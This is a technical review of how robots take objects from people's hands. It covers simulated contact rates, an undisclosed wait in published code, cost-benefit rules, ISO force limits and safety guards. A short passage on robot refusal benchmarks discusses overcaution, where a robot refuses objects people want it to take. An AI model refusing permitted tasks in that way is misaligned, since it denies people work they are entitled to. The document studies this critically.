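With waiting, the new policy succeeded in 75.2% of the default test scenes, averaged over three training runs, but touched the hand in 9.26%, nearly twice GA-DDPG's rate with waiting. The new policy rarely ran out of time, so it probably reached the hand more often and had more chances to touch it. A policy can therefore be more successful but less safe, and a designer who compared only success rates would miss this.

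Christen and colleagues' full policy, which received points from both the hand and the object, touched the hand in 9.26% of scenes. A version trained with only the object's points touched it in 24.1%. Realistic noise in the depth camera raised the full policy's contact rate to 13.2%. Contacts also became more frequent when the researchers deliberately labelled fingers as part of the object.

In a different physics simulator, the policy's success rate fell to 44.2%, mostly because the robot dropped more objects, but hand contact stayed almost the same at 9.49%. How a simulator models friction and grip probably matters more for holding an object than for avoiding a hand.

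### What people thought of the real arm

Christen (2025), in *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers*, describes the tests on a real arm more fully. Six people each handed ten objects to the robot under GA-DDPG and ten under the newer policy. The newer policy succeeded in 88.9% of handovers, compared with 80.0% for GA-DDPG, and completed its approach about a second sooner.

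However, people felt less safe with the newer policy than with GA-DDPG. Their average agreement with "I felt safe while the robot was moving" was 3.2 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for GA-DDPG. They also thought the newer policy was more likely to pinch them, at 2.7 compared with 2.0. One person said it was flexible but "may be too close to my finger". GA-DDPG tended to grasp whatever part of the object was nearest the robot, which kept the gripper away from the hand. The newer policy selected for a more secure grip, which could be closer to the fingers.

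Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their complaints fit the simulated results. Christen suggests adding force feedback and accounting for the distance between gripper and hand during training.

### A wait hidden in the code

Christen and colleagues also tested their policy in a "simultaneous" setting, where the robot may move from the start. The success rate was 68.75%, the hand contact rate was 8.80% and the average time was 6.41 seconds. Compared with waiting, the robot appeared to save 1.5 seconds without touching hands more often, which would be good evidence for reaching early.

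Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GenH2R*, then read the code. In the waiting setting, a parameter named TIME_WAIT kept the robot still for 3 seconds, the full length of the recorded movement. In the simultaneous setting, the parameter should have been zero but was 1.5 seconds, so the robot stood still for about half of the hand's movement. The time it appeared to save was exactly the difference between the two waits.

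According to Wang and colleagues, Christen added the delay after seeing that people usually move faster than the robot. It prevented collisions and kept the robot from trying to grasp an object before the person had finished picking it up from the table. But the published description of the setting did not mention the delay.

When Wang and colleagues retrained the policy without the delay, its success rate in the simultaneous setting fell from 68.75% to 25.69%. The missing delay may not account for the whole drop, because the retrained policy also did worse when it waited for the hand to stop, succeeding in 64.35% of scenes instead of 75.23%. They did not report hand contacts, so the additional failures could be touches, drops or timeouts.

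The 8.80% contact rate is therefore for a robot that waits for half of the movement, and nobody has published the rate for the same policy without the delay. Christen's 2025 thesis repeats the figure but describes the robot as free to move from the beginning. Anyone who installed the policy from that description and left out the delay could get a robot that failed about three times in four.

### Learning to start at once

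Wang and colleagues thought a robot should not make people wait, so they trained a policy to start immediately. They generated a million scenes in which a hand carries one of 3,266 objects along smooth, curving paths. A planning program then produced demonstrations for the policy to copy.

The planner has access to the hand's final position, which can make its demonstrations useless. If it sends the arm straight there, the policy has to copy movements that can't be explained by what the camera sees. A policy trained this way on the generated scenes succeeded in fewer than 1% of the default test scenes, even with waiting. If the planner instead follows the object's current position at every step, the arm zigzags and loses time. Wang and colleagues had the planner look ahead only as far as another network could predict from the movement so far, and then plan again.

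The resulting policy succeeded in 86.6% of the default test scenes when it waited and 85.7% when it started immediately. Starting immediately shortened the average movement from 8.81 to 6.58 seconds. Reaching early therefore doesn't have to reduce success as much as it did for GA-DDPG.

The effect on hands is less clear because Wang and colleagues counted collisions with the hand among the failures but did not list them separately. The policy failed in 14.3% of scenes when it started at once, so it hit the hand in at most 14.3% of them. In a test on a real arm, six people handed over five objects each. The robot succeeded in 27 of 30 straightforward handovers and 21 of 30 with longer, quicker movements.

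### Training for fewer contacts

*MobileH2R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a robot on wheels and measured how safer demonstrations affected contact. Its planner avoids both where the person's body is and where it is about to be. The robot must also finish in front of the person, because it could otherwise reach round them from behind without colliding.

The policy that learned from these demonstrations touched the person in 10.9% of scenes. The rate rose to 16.1% when the demonstrations were made without the look-ahead, and to 19.8% when they were made without the requirement to finish in front. These changes also lowered the success rate, by 4 and 8 percentage points on average, respectively.

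More varied training data can also help. In the thesis, Christen replaced the recorded hands with generated ones that grasp 1,175 objects. In a new test with 1,174 unfamiliar objects, the policy trained on generated hands touched the hand in 8.1% of scenes when the robot waited, compared with 13.9% for the policy trained on recordings.

The table compares the learned policies on HandoverSim's default test. The policy trained on generated hands probably had the hidden delay too, because Christen used the same training procedure and compared that policy with the unchanged 2023 results.

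| Policy | When the robot starts | Success | Hand contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-DDPG, trained on still objects | After the hand stops | 50.0% | 4.86% |
| The same | At once | 36.8% | 9.03% |
| Christen's, trained on recorded hands | After the hand stops | 75.2% | 9.26% |
| The same | After 1.5 s | 68.8% | 8.80% |
| Christen's, trained on generated hands | After the hand stops | 71.5% | 7.87% |
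| The same | Probably after 1.5 s | 70.6% | 7.18% |
| Trained on a million generated scenes | After the hand stops | 86.6% | Not reported |
| The same | At once | 85.7% | Not reported |

GA-DDPG is the only one of these policies with contact rates for both a full wait and an immediate start. So the best evidence on how waiting affects their contact with the hand is still 20 simulated touches by a network that was never trained on a moving object.

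### Vision-language-action models

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. *GIVE* (2026) describes one that fetches an object a person has indicated and brings it to them. The system estimates the pose of the person's hand and draws a ray from the fingertip onto the camera image, because conventional models of this kind largely cannot work out what someone intends by a gesture. A receiving robot with the same weakness might confuse a person offering a mug with one asking for it.

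The humanoid in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover* also gives objects to people. Its developers trained it on demonstrations with eight people and added a compliance controller beneath the learned policy. The controller responds faster than the policy when someone pushes or pulls. A robot that receives objects could use one too, because its policy may respond too slowly to a person who is still holding on.

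*Learning to Assist* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models that collaborate with people, cites a human-to-robot handover policy that Zhong and colleagues published the same year. The contact rates in the table come from networks trained only for handovers, so they may not apply to a general-purpose model that receives objects.

### A hand that never reacts

The simulated hand in HandoverSim replays a recorded motion and does not react to the robot, even if the gripper is about to hit it. The people in the recordings had no robot in front of them. Chao and colleagues defend this as a fair model of someone who is concentrating on another task and hands things over without looking. Anyone else might pull their fingers away or flinch into the gripper's path, so the simulation could overstate or understate the risk of contact.

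One comparison suggests that contact rates in simulation can be far higher than those with real people. The household-object robot that Yang and colleagues tested with members of their lab never touched a hand in 60 handovers. In HandoverSim, a version of the same system touched the hand in 17.4% of scenes, even though it had the object's exact position from the simulator. The tests differed in more than whether the hand was real, because Chao and colleagues gave the simulated version ready-made grasps and a simpler motion controller. But they also note that real people often adjust an object to help the robot.

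They checked the simulator against reality by comparing two systems that six people had tried. The system with the higher success rate and shorter time in the simulator also did better with people. With only two systems, this agreement could easily be a coincidence, and the check did not cover hand contact.

Later simulators make the person slightly more responsive. In GenH2R, the hand stops when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the object. This is realistic for a cooperative giver, but the policy gets no training with people who keep moving at the last moment. The generated hands also move at only 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, whereas people who handed a ring to the robot bear averaged 0.64. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real person might sense danger and withdraw their hand if the gripper approached quickly.

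*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar benchmark for robots that give objects to people, with a simulated hand that does not move. Four methods touched the hand in 3.6% to 10.2% of trials on average. These rates may be too low, because the simulator checks for contact last and records only the first failure in each trial.

An alternative is to record real people with a real robot. For *DexH2R*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 4,282 handovers from 39 people to a five-fingered robot hand, which an operator controlled with a glove. They argue that synthetic givers and receivers do not capture how real people and robots move. A policy that learns from these recordings can copy how the operator responded to each person, but the people in the recordings still can't respond to the policy.

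### Touches without force

HandoverSim counts any contact with the hand as the same failure, whether the side of the arm brushes a knuckle or the gripper clamps a fingertip. A contact rate of 9% could therefore mean that about one handover in eleven ends in a painful pinch, or in a harmless graze. The rate also can't be compared with the force limits in safety standards. Having the simulator report forces would not be enough to fix this, because it models the hand as a set of rigid parts with no soft flesh.

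Because the simulator stops at contact, the rule also can't distinguish a robot that opens its gripper as soon as it touches a finger from one that keeps squeezing, though the first is much safer. It also doesn't allow for light touches that the task makes unavoidable, as in ContactRL's pick-ups from a palm.

The simulated giver also lets go too readily. The hand releases the object once both gripper jaws have touched it for a tenth of a second. The simulation never includes a giver who is slow to let go, so the test can't show whether the robot would drag the person's fingers along with the object.

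### Every scene is an offer

In HandoverSim, every person holds out an object for the robot to take. A policy that reaches for anything in a human hand can get a perfect score, while one that waits for clearer signs of an offer risks a timeout. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a robot takes something that nobody has offered, and training on it could discourage caution.

The later simulators keep this assumption. GenH2R's more complex paths can resemble a person hesitating, but the robot can always take the object in the end. In MobileH2R, the simulated person may be sitting, running or dancing when the scene begins. They start to hand over the object when the robot comes within a metre, or after six seconds if it has not. A policy trained there may learn that approaching people makes them offer things. In a real kitchen, a robot using that policy might drive up to someone who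 is drinking as if they would hand over the mug.

The networks that decide when to close the gripper do not determine whether the person wants to give up the object. Christen and colleagues trained theirs on whether a grasp succeeded in the simulator, so it outputs the chance of a successful grasp. The policy in *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) also produces a grasp probability at each step, which lets it adapt its timing to the person. A mug held steadily near someone's mouth could score highly because it is easy to grasp, even though nobody has offered it. Christen acknowledges that in a realistic setting the robot should take an object only once the person wants to hand it over.

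## How to weigh time saved against risk to the body

A designer can compare the seconds an early reach saves with the contacts it adds by putting both in the same unit. Let the harm of a contact be the number of seconds a person would willingly wait to avoid it. The simplest rule is that the robot should reach early only if

extra chance of contact × harm of a contact < time saved

Chao and colleagues ran the learned policy GA-DDPG in HandoverSim with and without waiting. Starting at once saved 2.49 seconds on average and raised the share of scenes with hand contact by 4.17 percentage points. At that rate, 24 early starts would save about a minute in total and cause one extra hand contact, so the break-even harm is about 60 seconds (2.49 / 0.0417). If people would rather wait a minute than have that contact, the robot should wait.

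The same calculation gives a break-even of 38 seconds on the benchmark's test with separate people, 47 on the test with separate objects and about 430 on the test with left hands, where the contact rate hardly changed. Even the 60-second figure is imprecise, because it rests on only 20 contacts. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in contact rate runs from about 2 percentage points fewer contacts to 10 points more. At 10 points more, the break-even falls to 25 seconds.

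### When waiting is also faster

For GA-DDPG, there was no real tradeoff between saving time and reducing risk. The policy also succeeded more often when it waited, and the average times exclude failed attempts, which can take up to 13 seconds each.

If attempts ending in a drop or a contact lasted as long as successful ones, the waiting version would have spent about 1,260 seconds on the 144 scenes and completed 72 handovers, or 17.5 seconds per handover. The version that started at once would have spent about 1,035 seconds and completed 53, or 19.5 seconds per handover. Waiting would still take less time per completed handover if drops and contacts had taken no time.

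With a better policy, starting early can involve a real trade-off between time and safety. The GenH2R policy succeeded almost as often when it started at once as when it waited, and it saved 2.2 seconds on average, but nobody has published its contact rates. If starting early added one percentage point of contact, it would break even if each contact were as bad as a delay of over three and a half minutes. If it added five points, the break-even delay would be 45 seconds.

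### Rare injuries dominate the sum

The rule needs a single number for the harm of a contact, but that harm varies greatly with the part of the body hit and the object being held. For a blunt knock, Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 250 newtons on the back of the hand, 170 on the forearm muscle and 70 at the base of the neck. They warn that each limit holds only for the spot they tested, because pain thresholds vary substantially even within small regions of the body. The object matters because a nudge that is harmless to someone holding a sponge could cause a cut if the person were holding a knife.

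In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 contacts are brushes a person would wait 2 seconds to avoid, 49 are pinches they would wait five minutes to avoid, and one breaks a finger, which they would give up 500 hours to avoid. The brushes and pinches alone average 17 seconds per contact, well below the 60-second break-even. Including the broken finger raises the average to about 30 minutes.

If a finger broke once in 100,000 contacts, the average would be 35 seconds and the early reach would pass. It would fail if breaks were more common than about one in 41,000 contacts. A designer would therefore need to know the rate of an injury too rare to show up in any of the handover experiments. The rule is still useful for comparing mild contacts with delay, but it isn't a safe way to decide how much risk of serious injury to accept.

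### Who gains the time

The total time saved also doesn't show who benefits. A worker who gave 200 objects a day to a robot with GA-DDPG's simulated rates would have about eight more contacts a day, and the handovers would take about eight minutes less. The employer may get most of that time, although all the contacts are with the worker's hands. The worker might accept the extra contacts for an eight-minute longer break but not for eight minutes of extra production.

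At home, the person who might be pinched is often the person who saves the time, so it makes more sense to let them choose how readily the robot takes an object instead of waiting. They may not want the fastest setting. Huang and colleagues suggest that people doing chores such as unloading groceries may prefer working at their own pace to making the team as efficient as possible. A child or a confused patient can't make that choice in the same way, and a visitor may not know that someone else has made it for them.

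### Limits that time cannot buy off

Safety standards limit what a robot may do to a person's body, and designers may look for time savings only within those limits. The limits on how hard a robot may press are the same whether it would save one second or ten.

A robot can often save a good deal of time by choosing a better path. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes a planner for robots that must slow down near people. Because the permitted speed depends on where the person is and how they are moving, the shortest path may not be the quickest. The planner estimates how much the person's presence would delay the arm at each point, then looks for the path with the lowest total time.

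Suppose a direct path to a mug is 50 centimetres long, but 20 centimetres of it pass near the person's face, where the arm may move at only 0.13 metres per second. If the arm covers the rest at 0.72 metres per second, the reach takes about two seconds. A 90-centimetre detour at chest height or below, all at 0.72 metres per second, takes 1.25 seconds, so it is both quicker and safer.

Predicting people's movements better also helps. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares two ways to mark out the space a person's body could reach next. One follows ISO 13855 and assumes that any part of the body may move at 2.0 metres per second in any direction. The other predicts the movement from camera images and adds a margin calibrated on recorded errors. The median volume of the predicted regions was 7.6 times smaller. For a sphere, that would roughly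 halve the radius. A robot could then come closer before it had to brake, under the same rule that it must stop in time.

Fixed limits would still allow a robot to knock someone's hand at every handover, as long as each knock stayed just under the limit. They also already involve a trade-off, because a standards committee decided that the pain threshold of a fairly tolerant person was strict enough. But the committee makes that decision in advance and for everyone, without considering a particular robot's production target. It makes sense to use fixed limits to rule out serious harm, then apply the break-even rule to the milder contacts that remain.

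### Severity, exposure and avoidability

Machine safety engineers assess the harm that remains using ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, which combines the severity of the possible harm with its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could avoid or limit the harm.

A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, includes a decision tree that turns three of these factors into a required reliability for the safety controls:

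1. Is the likely injury slight and reversible, or serious?
2. Is exposure rare and brief, or frequent or long?
3. Could the person avoid the harm, or hardly at all?

The answers determine a performance level from *a*, the least demanding, to *e*, the most demanding. The table applies the tree to some handovers. Its classifications are illustrative, since an engineer would have to assess the actual robot.

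| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Avoidable? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded gripper slowly nudges a free hand, many times an hour | Slight | Frequent | Yes | *b* |
| Weak gripper pinches a fingertip, many times an hour | Slight | Frequent | Hardly | *c* |
| Strong gripper could break a finger, once a day | Serious | Rare | Hardly | *d* |
| The same gripper, many times an hour | Serious | Frequent | Hardly | *e* |

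At level *d*, the safety controls must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The prediction method in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* met that limit in its simulated evaluation, although about 1 in 6,000 of its predictions missed the person's true position.

The tree does not include time saved. A designer who wants a less demanding level has to change the hazard, for example by fitting a weaker gripper that can't break a finger if it pinches one. Waiting affects the third factor, which is whether the person can pull away. People are more likely to pull away in time if their hand has stopped in front of a slow, visible gripper than if it meets the gripper halfway. Someone who can't pull away at all doesn't have that protection, whatever the robot does.

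### The case against strict limits

Behrens and colleagues, who measure pain thresholds, expect limits based on the onset of pain to make robots slow, and they ask whether such limits are too conservative to justify the lost productivity. Bruising seems to begin at about three times the load at which pain begins, so they call for a discussion about basing future standards on slightly more severe effects, such as the onset of injury.

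The objection has some merit. A factory that finds a collaborative robot too slow may put a faster one behind a fence, or have people keep doing the repetitive lifting meant for the robot. That lifting can injure them too. A limit that prevents a few sore fingers but leads to more back injuries would do more harm than good.

For a handover near the face, however, tripling the force limits would save less time than keeping the arm below chest height. In the spring model, permissible speed is proportional to force, so the arm could move near the face at 0.39 metres per second instead of 0.13, and a 50-centimetre reach would take 1.3 seconds instead of 3.8. Below chest height, the same reach would take about 0.7 seconds under the present limits. Tripling the speed would also multiply the arm's kinetic energy by nine.

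The present limit for a free hand already lets an arm move faster than people seem to like. Pan and colleagues found that people were less comfortable with a robot bear at 0.69 metres per second than at lower speeds, and the spring model permits about that speed even when the hand is moving toward the arm. Looser limits would therefore help most where the robot might hit a face or trap a hand against a counter, but a rough ratio between pain and bruising is a poor basis for setting limits there. The objection is stronger for tasks in which contact is rare and the arm travels a long way.

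### What waiting costs the person

Two and a half seconds may or may not matter, depending on what the person is holding. An adult's outstretched arm weighs roughly 3.5 kilograms and puts a turning force of about 10 newton-metres on the shoulder. A 300-gram mug held 60 centimetres from the shoulder adds less than 2 newton-metres. A 2-kilogram pan of hot water at the same distance adds about 12, more than doubling the load, and may also expose the person to steam.

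For the pan, the rule needs another term:

extra chance of contact × harm of a contact < time saved + extra chance of a drop × harm of a drop

Suppose the longer hold raises the chance of dropping the pan by 1 in 1,000, and the person would give up 100 hours to avoid the scald. That risk adds 360 seconds to the right-hand side, compared with 2.5 seconds for the time itself. If the person is frail or has shaky hands, the chance of a drop could be high enough to matter even with a full mug.

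Reaching early could cause a spill if the gripper bumps or tugs the pan, so it's better to shorten the time the person holds the pan without moving the arm near their hand. The robot could have its gripper in place before the person lifts the pan, or the person could put the pan on a heatproof surface for the robot to collect.

People also lose patience, and an impatient giver might push the object into a gripper that is about to close. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites older research in which most people would wait only 2 seconds for a computer to respond, lost attention after about 10, and gave up after about 15. Those figures describe people at a screen with nothing in their hands, so designers can't use them to set a limit for handovers. The paper also suggests that a long wait may lead people to think the robot's task is difficult.

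Hawkins, Vo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic human action prediction and wait-sensitive planning for responsive human-robot collaboration*, describe a robot that supplies parts to someone assembling an object. It estimates the probability over time that the person will need each part, and chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty for waiting. *Optimization of the Waiting Time for H-R Coordination* (2017) adds a penalty for robot visits that are wasted because the person is not ready. It sets this penalty at 1 and varies the penalty for human waiting from 0.1 to 20.

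Both approaches weigh one kind of lost time against another. A designer could add a contact penalty to either, but would then have to assign a number to the rare injuries that make the simple rule unreliable.

### When to watch for another second

So far we have assumed the robot knows that the person is offering the object. If it is unsure, it can also watch for longer, but this is worth the delay only if what it sees could change what it does.

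Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person at the counter is offering the mug. If they are and the robot doesn't take it, the person loses 5 seconds. The robot can also watch for 1 more second to get a fresh reading that is right 93% of the time. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, in seconds, for three levels of harm from a mistaken reach.

| Harm of a mistaken reach | Reach now | Hold back | Watch, then choose |
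|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (arm comes partway and stops) | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 60 s (gripper closes on a mug) | 18 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 600 s (gripper closes on a knife) | 180 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The robot should start its arm's harmless first movement at once, but watch before closing on the mug. Watching is a waste of time with the knife, because the robot would hold back whatever it saw. Even when a reading suggests that the person is offering the knife, a 3% chance of a mistake remains, with an average loss of 19 seconds.

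If a spoken question took 3 seconds and always got a clear answer, the figure for asking would be 3 seconds in every row. Asking would then be the best choice for the knife, but slightly worse than watching in the case of the mug. Real answers are less reliable than that, and the second reading may also be less reliable than assumed. If a sleeve hides the person's hand from the camera, the robot learns little from another second of the same view.

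*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) reports that it is hard to get common planning algorithms to choose actions that only gather information, especially when the robot won't use the information until much later. For example, a robot may need to ask whether the person wants it to clear the table well before anyone lifts a mug.

### Asking, or holding out an open gripper

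A robot can ask for an object by holding its gripper open and still, leaving the person to decide whether to put the object in it. This works without speech, and the person loses little by ignoring it. But a busy person may feel hurried by it, and someone with limited reach may be unable to use it. A spoken question suits those people better, provided they can hear it and the robot doesn't ask every minute.

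*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks a question only when the expected information is worth the interruption. The robot measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the possibilities are equally likely, and calculates how much each possible answer would reduce it. If there is a 50% chance that the person is offering the object, a clear yes or no provides one bit of information. If the chance is 95%, the answer provides only 0.29 bits on average, so asking is less likely to be worth the interruption.

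Entropy doesn't measure how much harm a wrong grasp could do, so a robot deciding whether to take an object from someone has to consider that harm as well. A 5% chance of being wrong has the same entropy with a sponge as with a knife, but it is tolerable only with the sponge.

A simpler method is a confidence threshold. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot sharing a workspace with a person uses the person's distance and direction to estimate which task they are heading for. The robot switches to a different task only if its confidence passes a threshold and it is not yet close to its current target. These conditions keep it from switching back and forth between tasks. The second condition would be dangerous near a hand, though, because if a person draws a mug back at the last moment, the robot has to change its plan when it is closest to the hand.

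### Deciding when the robot is unsure enough

A threshold is only as good as the confidence figures behind it, and learned models are often overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how KnowNo, a system published in 2023, deals with this. Its method, conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Collect example situations in which people have marked the correct action.
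2. Have the model score the possible actions in each one.
3. Set a cut-off so that the correct action passes it in a chosen share of the examples, such as 95%.
4. In a new situation, keep every action that passes the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks for help.

The guarantee is an average over all situations, and it holds only if new situations resemble the examples. Suppose one person in twenty has a tremor, and the robot misreads every one of them but nobody else. The robot would still meet a 95% guarantee. A designer who wants the guarantee to protect people with tremors has to check the robot's error rate for them separately.

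KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it decides. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system draws several possible movements from a learned policy and predicts how each would turn out. A vision-language model then compares descriptions of the outcomes with the instruction. The options always include "none of the above". If one movement passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out, and if several do, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over and correct the policy.

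Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that trusted the model's confidence as given. They tested the system on handling objects such as blocks, not on handovers, but the distinction would be useful at the counter. The robot can ask "Do you want me to take that?" to find out whether the person is offering the mug. But if every grasp the policy can produce would touch the person's thumb, asking doesn't help, and the robot should say that it can't take the mug safely.

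By default, most robot planners decline or ask far too rarely. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked about 39.0% of them, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model made for robots, did so for 16.5%. Cautionary instructions and worked examples raised the robotics model's rate to as much as 93.6%. However, a robot that refused everything would score 100%, so this rate can't show whether the added cautions and examples would also make the robot refuse mugs that people want it to take.

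The design of *HazardArena* (2026) would expose both faults. It pairs a safe scene with an unsafe one that has the same layout and needs the same movements, so a policy can't pass as safe just by failing at the task. Training on safe tasks alone made policies better at handling objects but didn't teach them to refuse unsafe tasks. A handover version could pair a person offering a mug with a person holding the same mug in the same place while talking to someone else.

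### Whether robot models recognise danger

To treat a knife differently from a sponge, a robot must first recognise that the knife is dangerous. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of knowledge. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, with undesirable situations based partly on hospital injury reports. Giving a model written rules raised its agreement with the desired answers to at most 84.3%.

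The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers a robot's possible actions in more detail. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote 319 short scenarios and generated 287 videos from US emergency department records. Models had to identify the most likely injury, rate its severity, and predict how a proposed action would change the risk. For the videos, they also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. A further 164 images tested whether models stayed within a robot's physical limits, such as how much it could lift.

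On average, three leading models of 2025 identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time. The top score for judging whether an action was safe was only 74%. Models did worse with video than with text, and they broke the stated physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of the images. Small, fast models, the kind most likely to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

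The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes. It tests a model that supervises a robot and passes instructions to a separate vision-language-action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervising model has to do four things:

- refuse tasks that would break the robot's operating limits
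- trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- withhold tasks that the action model probably can't do
- ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is ambiguous

The last of these comes closest to judging an offer. In the announcement, Parada gives no scores for the new benchmark but says that the supervising model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is Google's safest robotics model so far on tests of following safety constraints and detecting people nearby.

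Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model stops a humanoid when a person is near and resumes only when the area is clear. That is sensible for most work, but a robot that always did it could never take a mug from someone's hand. Handovers need an exception to this rule, and the model's timing is too coarse to manage them alone. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average when finding the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A hand moving at 0.64 metres per second covers about 60 centimetres in that time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also states that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated function. Such a model can help decide whether to accept an object such as a knife, but faster and simpler controls have to protect the person's fingers during the handover.

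### A decision table

A robot can decide most cases by checking whether the offer is clear, whether the object could cause serious harm, and whether the person could notice a problem and pull their hand away. It should assume they couldn't if they have numb fingers, a tremor or an elbow against a wall, or if they are looking elsewhere. If the robot can't tell, it should assume the more dangerous possibility.

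The force and speed limits apply in every row. "Reach early" applies only to the arm's approach, and the gripper should still close gently, after the person's hand has stopped. If a row calls for a surface but there is none, or the person can't put the object down, the robot should keep back and call someone else to help.

| Offer | Object | Able to withdraw | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
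| Clear | Harmless | Yes | Reach early and stop just short of the hand before grasping |
| Clear | Harmless | No | Wait for the hand to stop, then approach slowly, or hold out an open gripper if the person can reach it |
| Clear | Dangerous | Yes | Have the person put the object on a surface, or hold out a still gripper if they can place it without their fingers near the jaws |
| Clear | Dangerous | No | Have the person put the object on a surface and collect it once their hand is clear |
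| Unclear | Harmless | Yes | Come partway, watch for another second, and ask if still unsure |
| Unclear | Harmless | No | Stay still and ask |
| Unclear | Dangerous | Yes | Stay out of reach and ask; if the answer is yes, use a surface |
| Unclear | Dangerous | No | Stay out of reach, ask, and collect the object only from a surface |

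## How to check that a learned policy keeps to the limits

A robot taking a mug from someone should not hit or squeeze their hand harder than the contact limits allow, and it should not reach for the mug unless they are offering it. Checking that a learned policy meets these two requirements takes different kinds of evidence.

An engineer can state the claim about contact in physical quantities. For example, if the robot touches a hand, the force must stay below 140 newtons when the hand is trapped and 280 newtons when it is free. Instruments can measure all of this, so a program can calculate in advance whether a movement might exceed the limit.

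The claim about offers depends on what the person intends, which no sensor measures. A program can enforce a measurable substitute, such as requiring the hand to have been still for half a second, but people also hold still for other reasons. A proof can therefore cover contact, under certain assumptions, but measuring how often the robot misjudges an offer requires tests with people.

### A guard between the policy and the motors

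Training a policy to be careful helps, but it does not guarantee that the policy will keep to the limits. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the total cost of safety violations by 83.6% in tasks where a mobile robot handled objects. In practice, developers therefore add fixed rules, such as a safety guard, which is a separate program that checks each movement the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. An engineer can analyse the guard without understanding the neural network.

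Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a guard for an arm mounted on a table where a person is also working. The policy chooses a new target position five times a second. The guard runs 250 times a second, and each time it follows these steps:

1. Plan the next 4 milliseconds of movement toward the target, followed by an emergency stop along the same path.
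2. Calculate everywhere the person's body could be before the arm has stopped, assuming that no part of it moves faster than 2.0 metres per second.
3. Calculate all the space the arm would pass through.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, allow the next 4 milliseconds of movement.
5. If they overlap, carry out the emergency stop that passed the previous check.

The regions in steps 2 and 3 come from reachable sets, which contain every state a person or robot could reach within a given time. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could move anywhere within 60 centimetres of its current position in that time. This region is large, but the guard recalculates it before the hand can move more than 8 millimetres, so the arm can keep moving until it has to brake.

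The proof works because the arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and begins a movement only when a stop has already passed the check. That stop is still available whatever the policy proposes next.

Thumm and Althoff tested the guard in simulation with recorded human movements. The robot had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the guard and in none with it. Both versions ended up reaching their targets about 65% of the time. Around 10% of the guarded episodes ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as a safe collision.

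### Letting the gripper touch the hand

That guard stops the arm before anyone can touch it, so the robot can never take a mug from a person's hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* presents a later version, SARA shield, which permits contact at low energy.

When the two regions overlap, SARA shield checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. It rules this out if the gap is wider than the body part or if the robot is moving away from the surface. It then compares the robot's kinetic energy with a limit that depends on the body part, the shape of the robot's surface and whether trapping is possible. The table gives the limits for a hand and the speed at which an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms would reach each one. The researchers calculated that mass for their arm in one of their collision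 tests.

| Shape touching the hand | Limit if the hand could be trapped | Limit if the hand is free |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.15 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.97 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.65 m/s) |

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface, because they come from different sources. The limits for blunt surfaces come from the ISO standard and are based on pain. Those for wedges come from studies of skin damage, in which the researchers assume that human skin resembles the skin of dew claws, the small claws on some animals' legs. A robot could therefore stay within the limit for a wedge and still cause pain.

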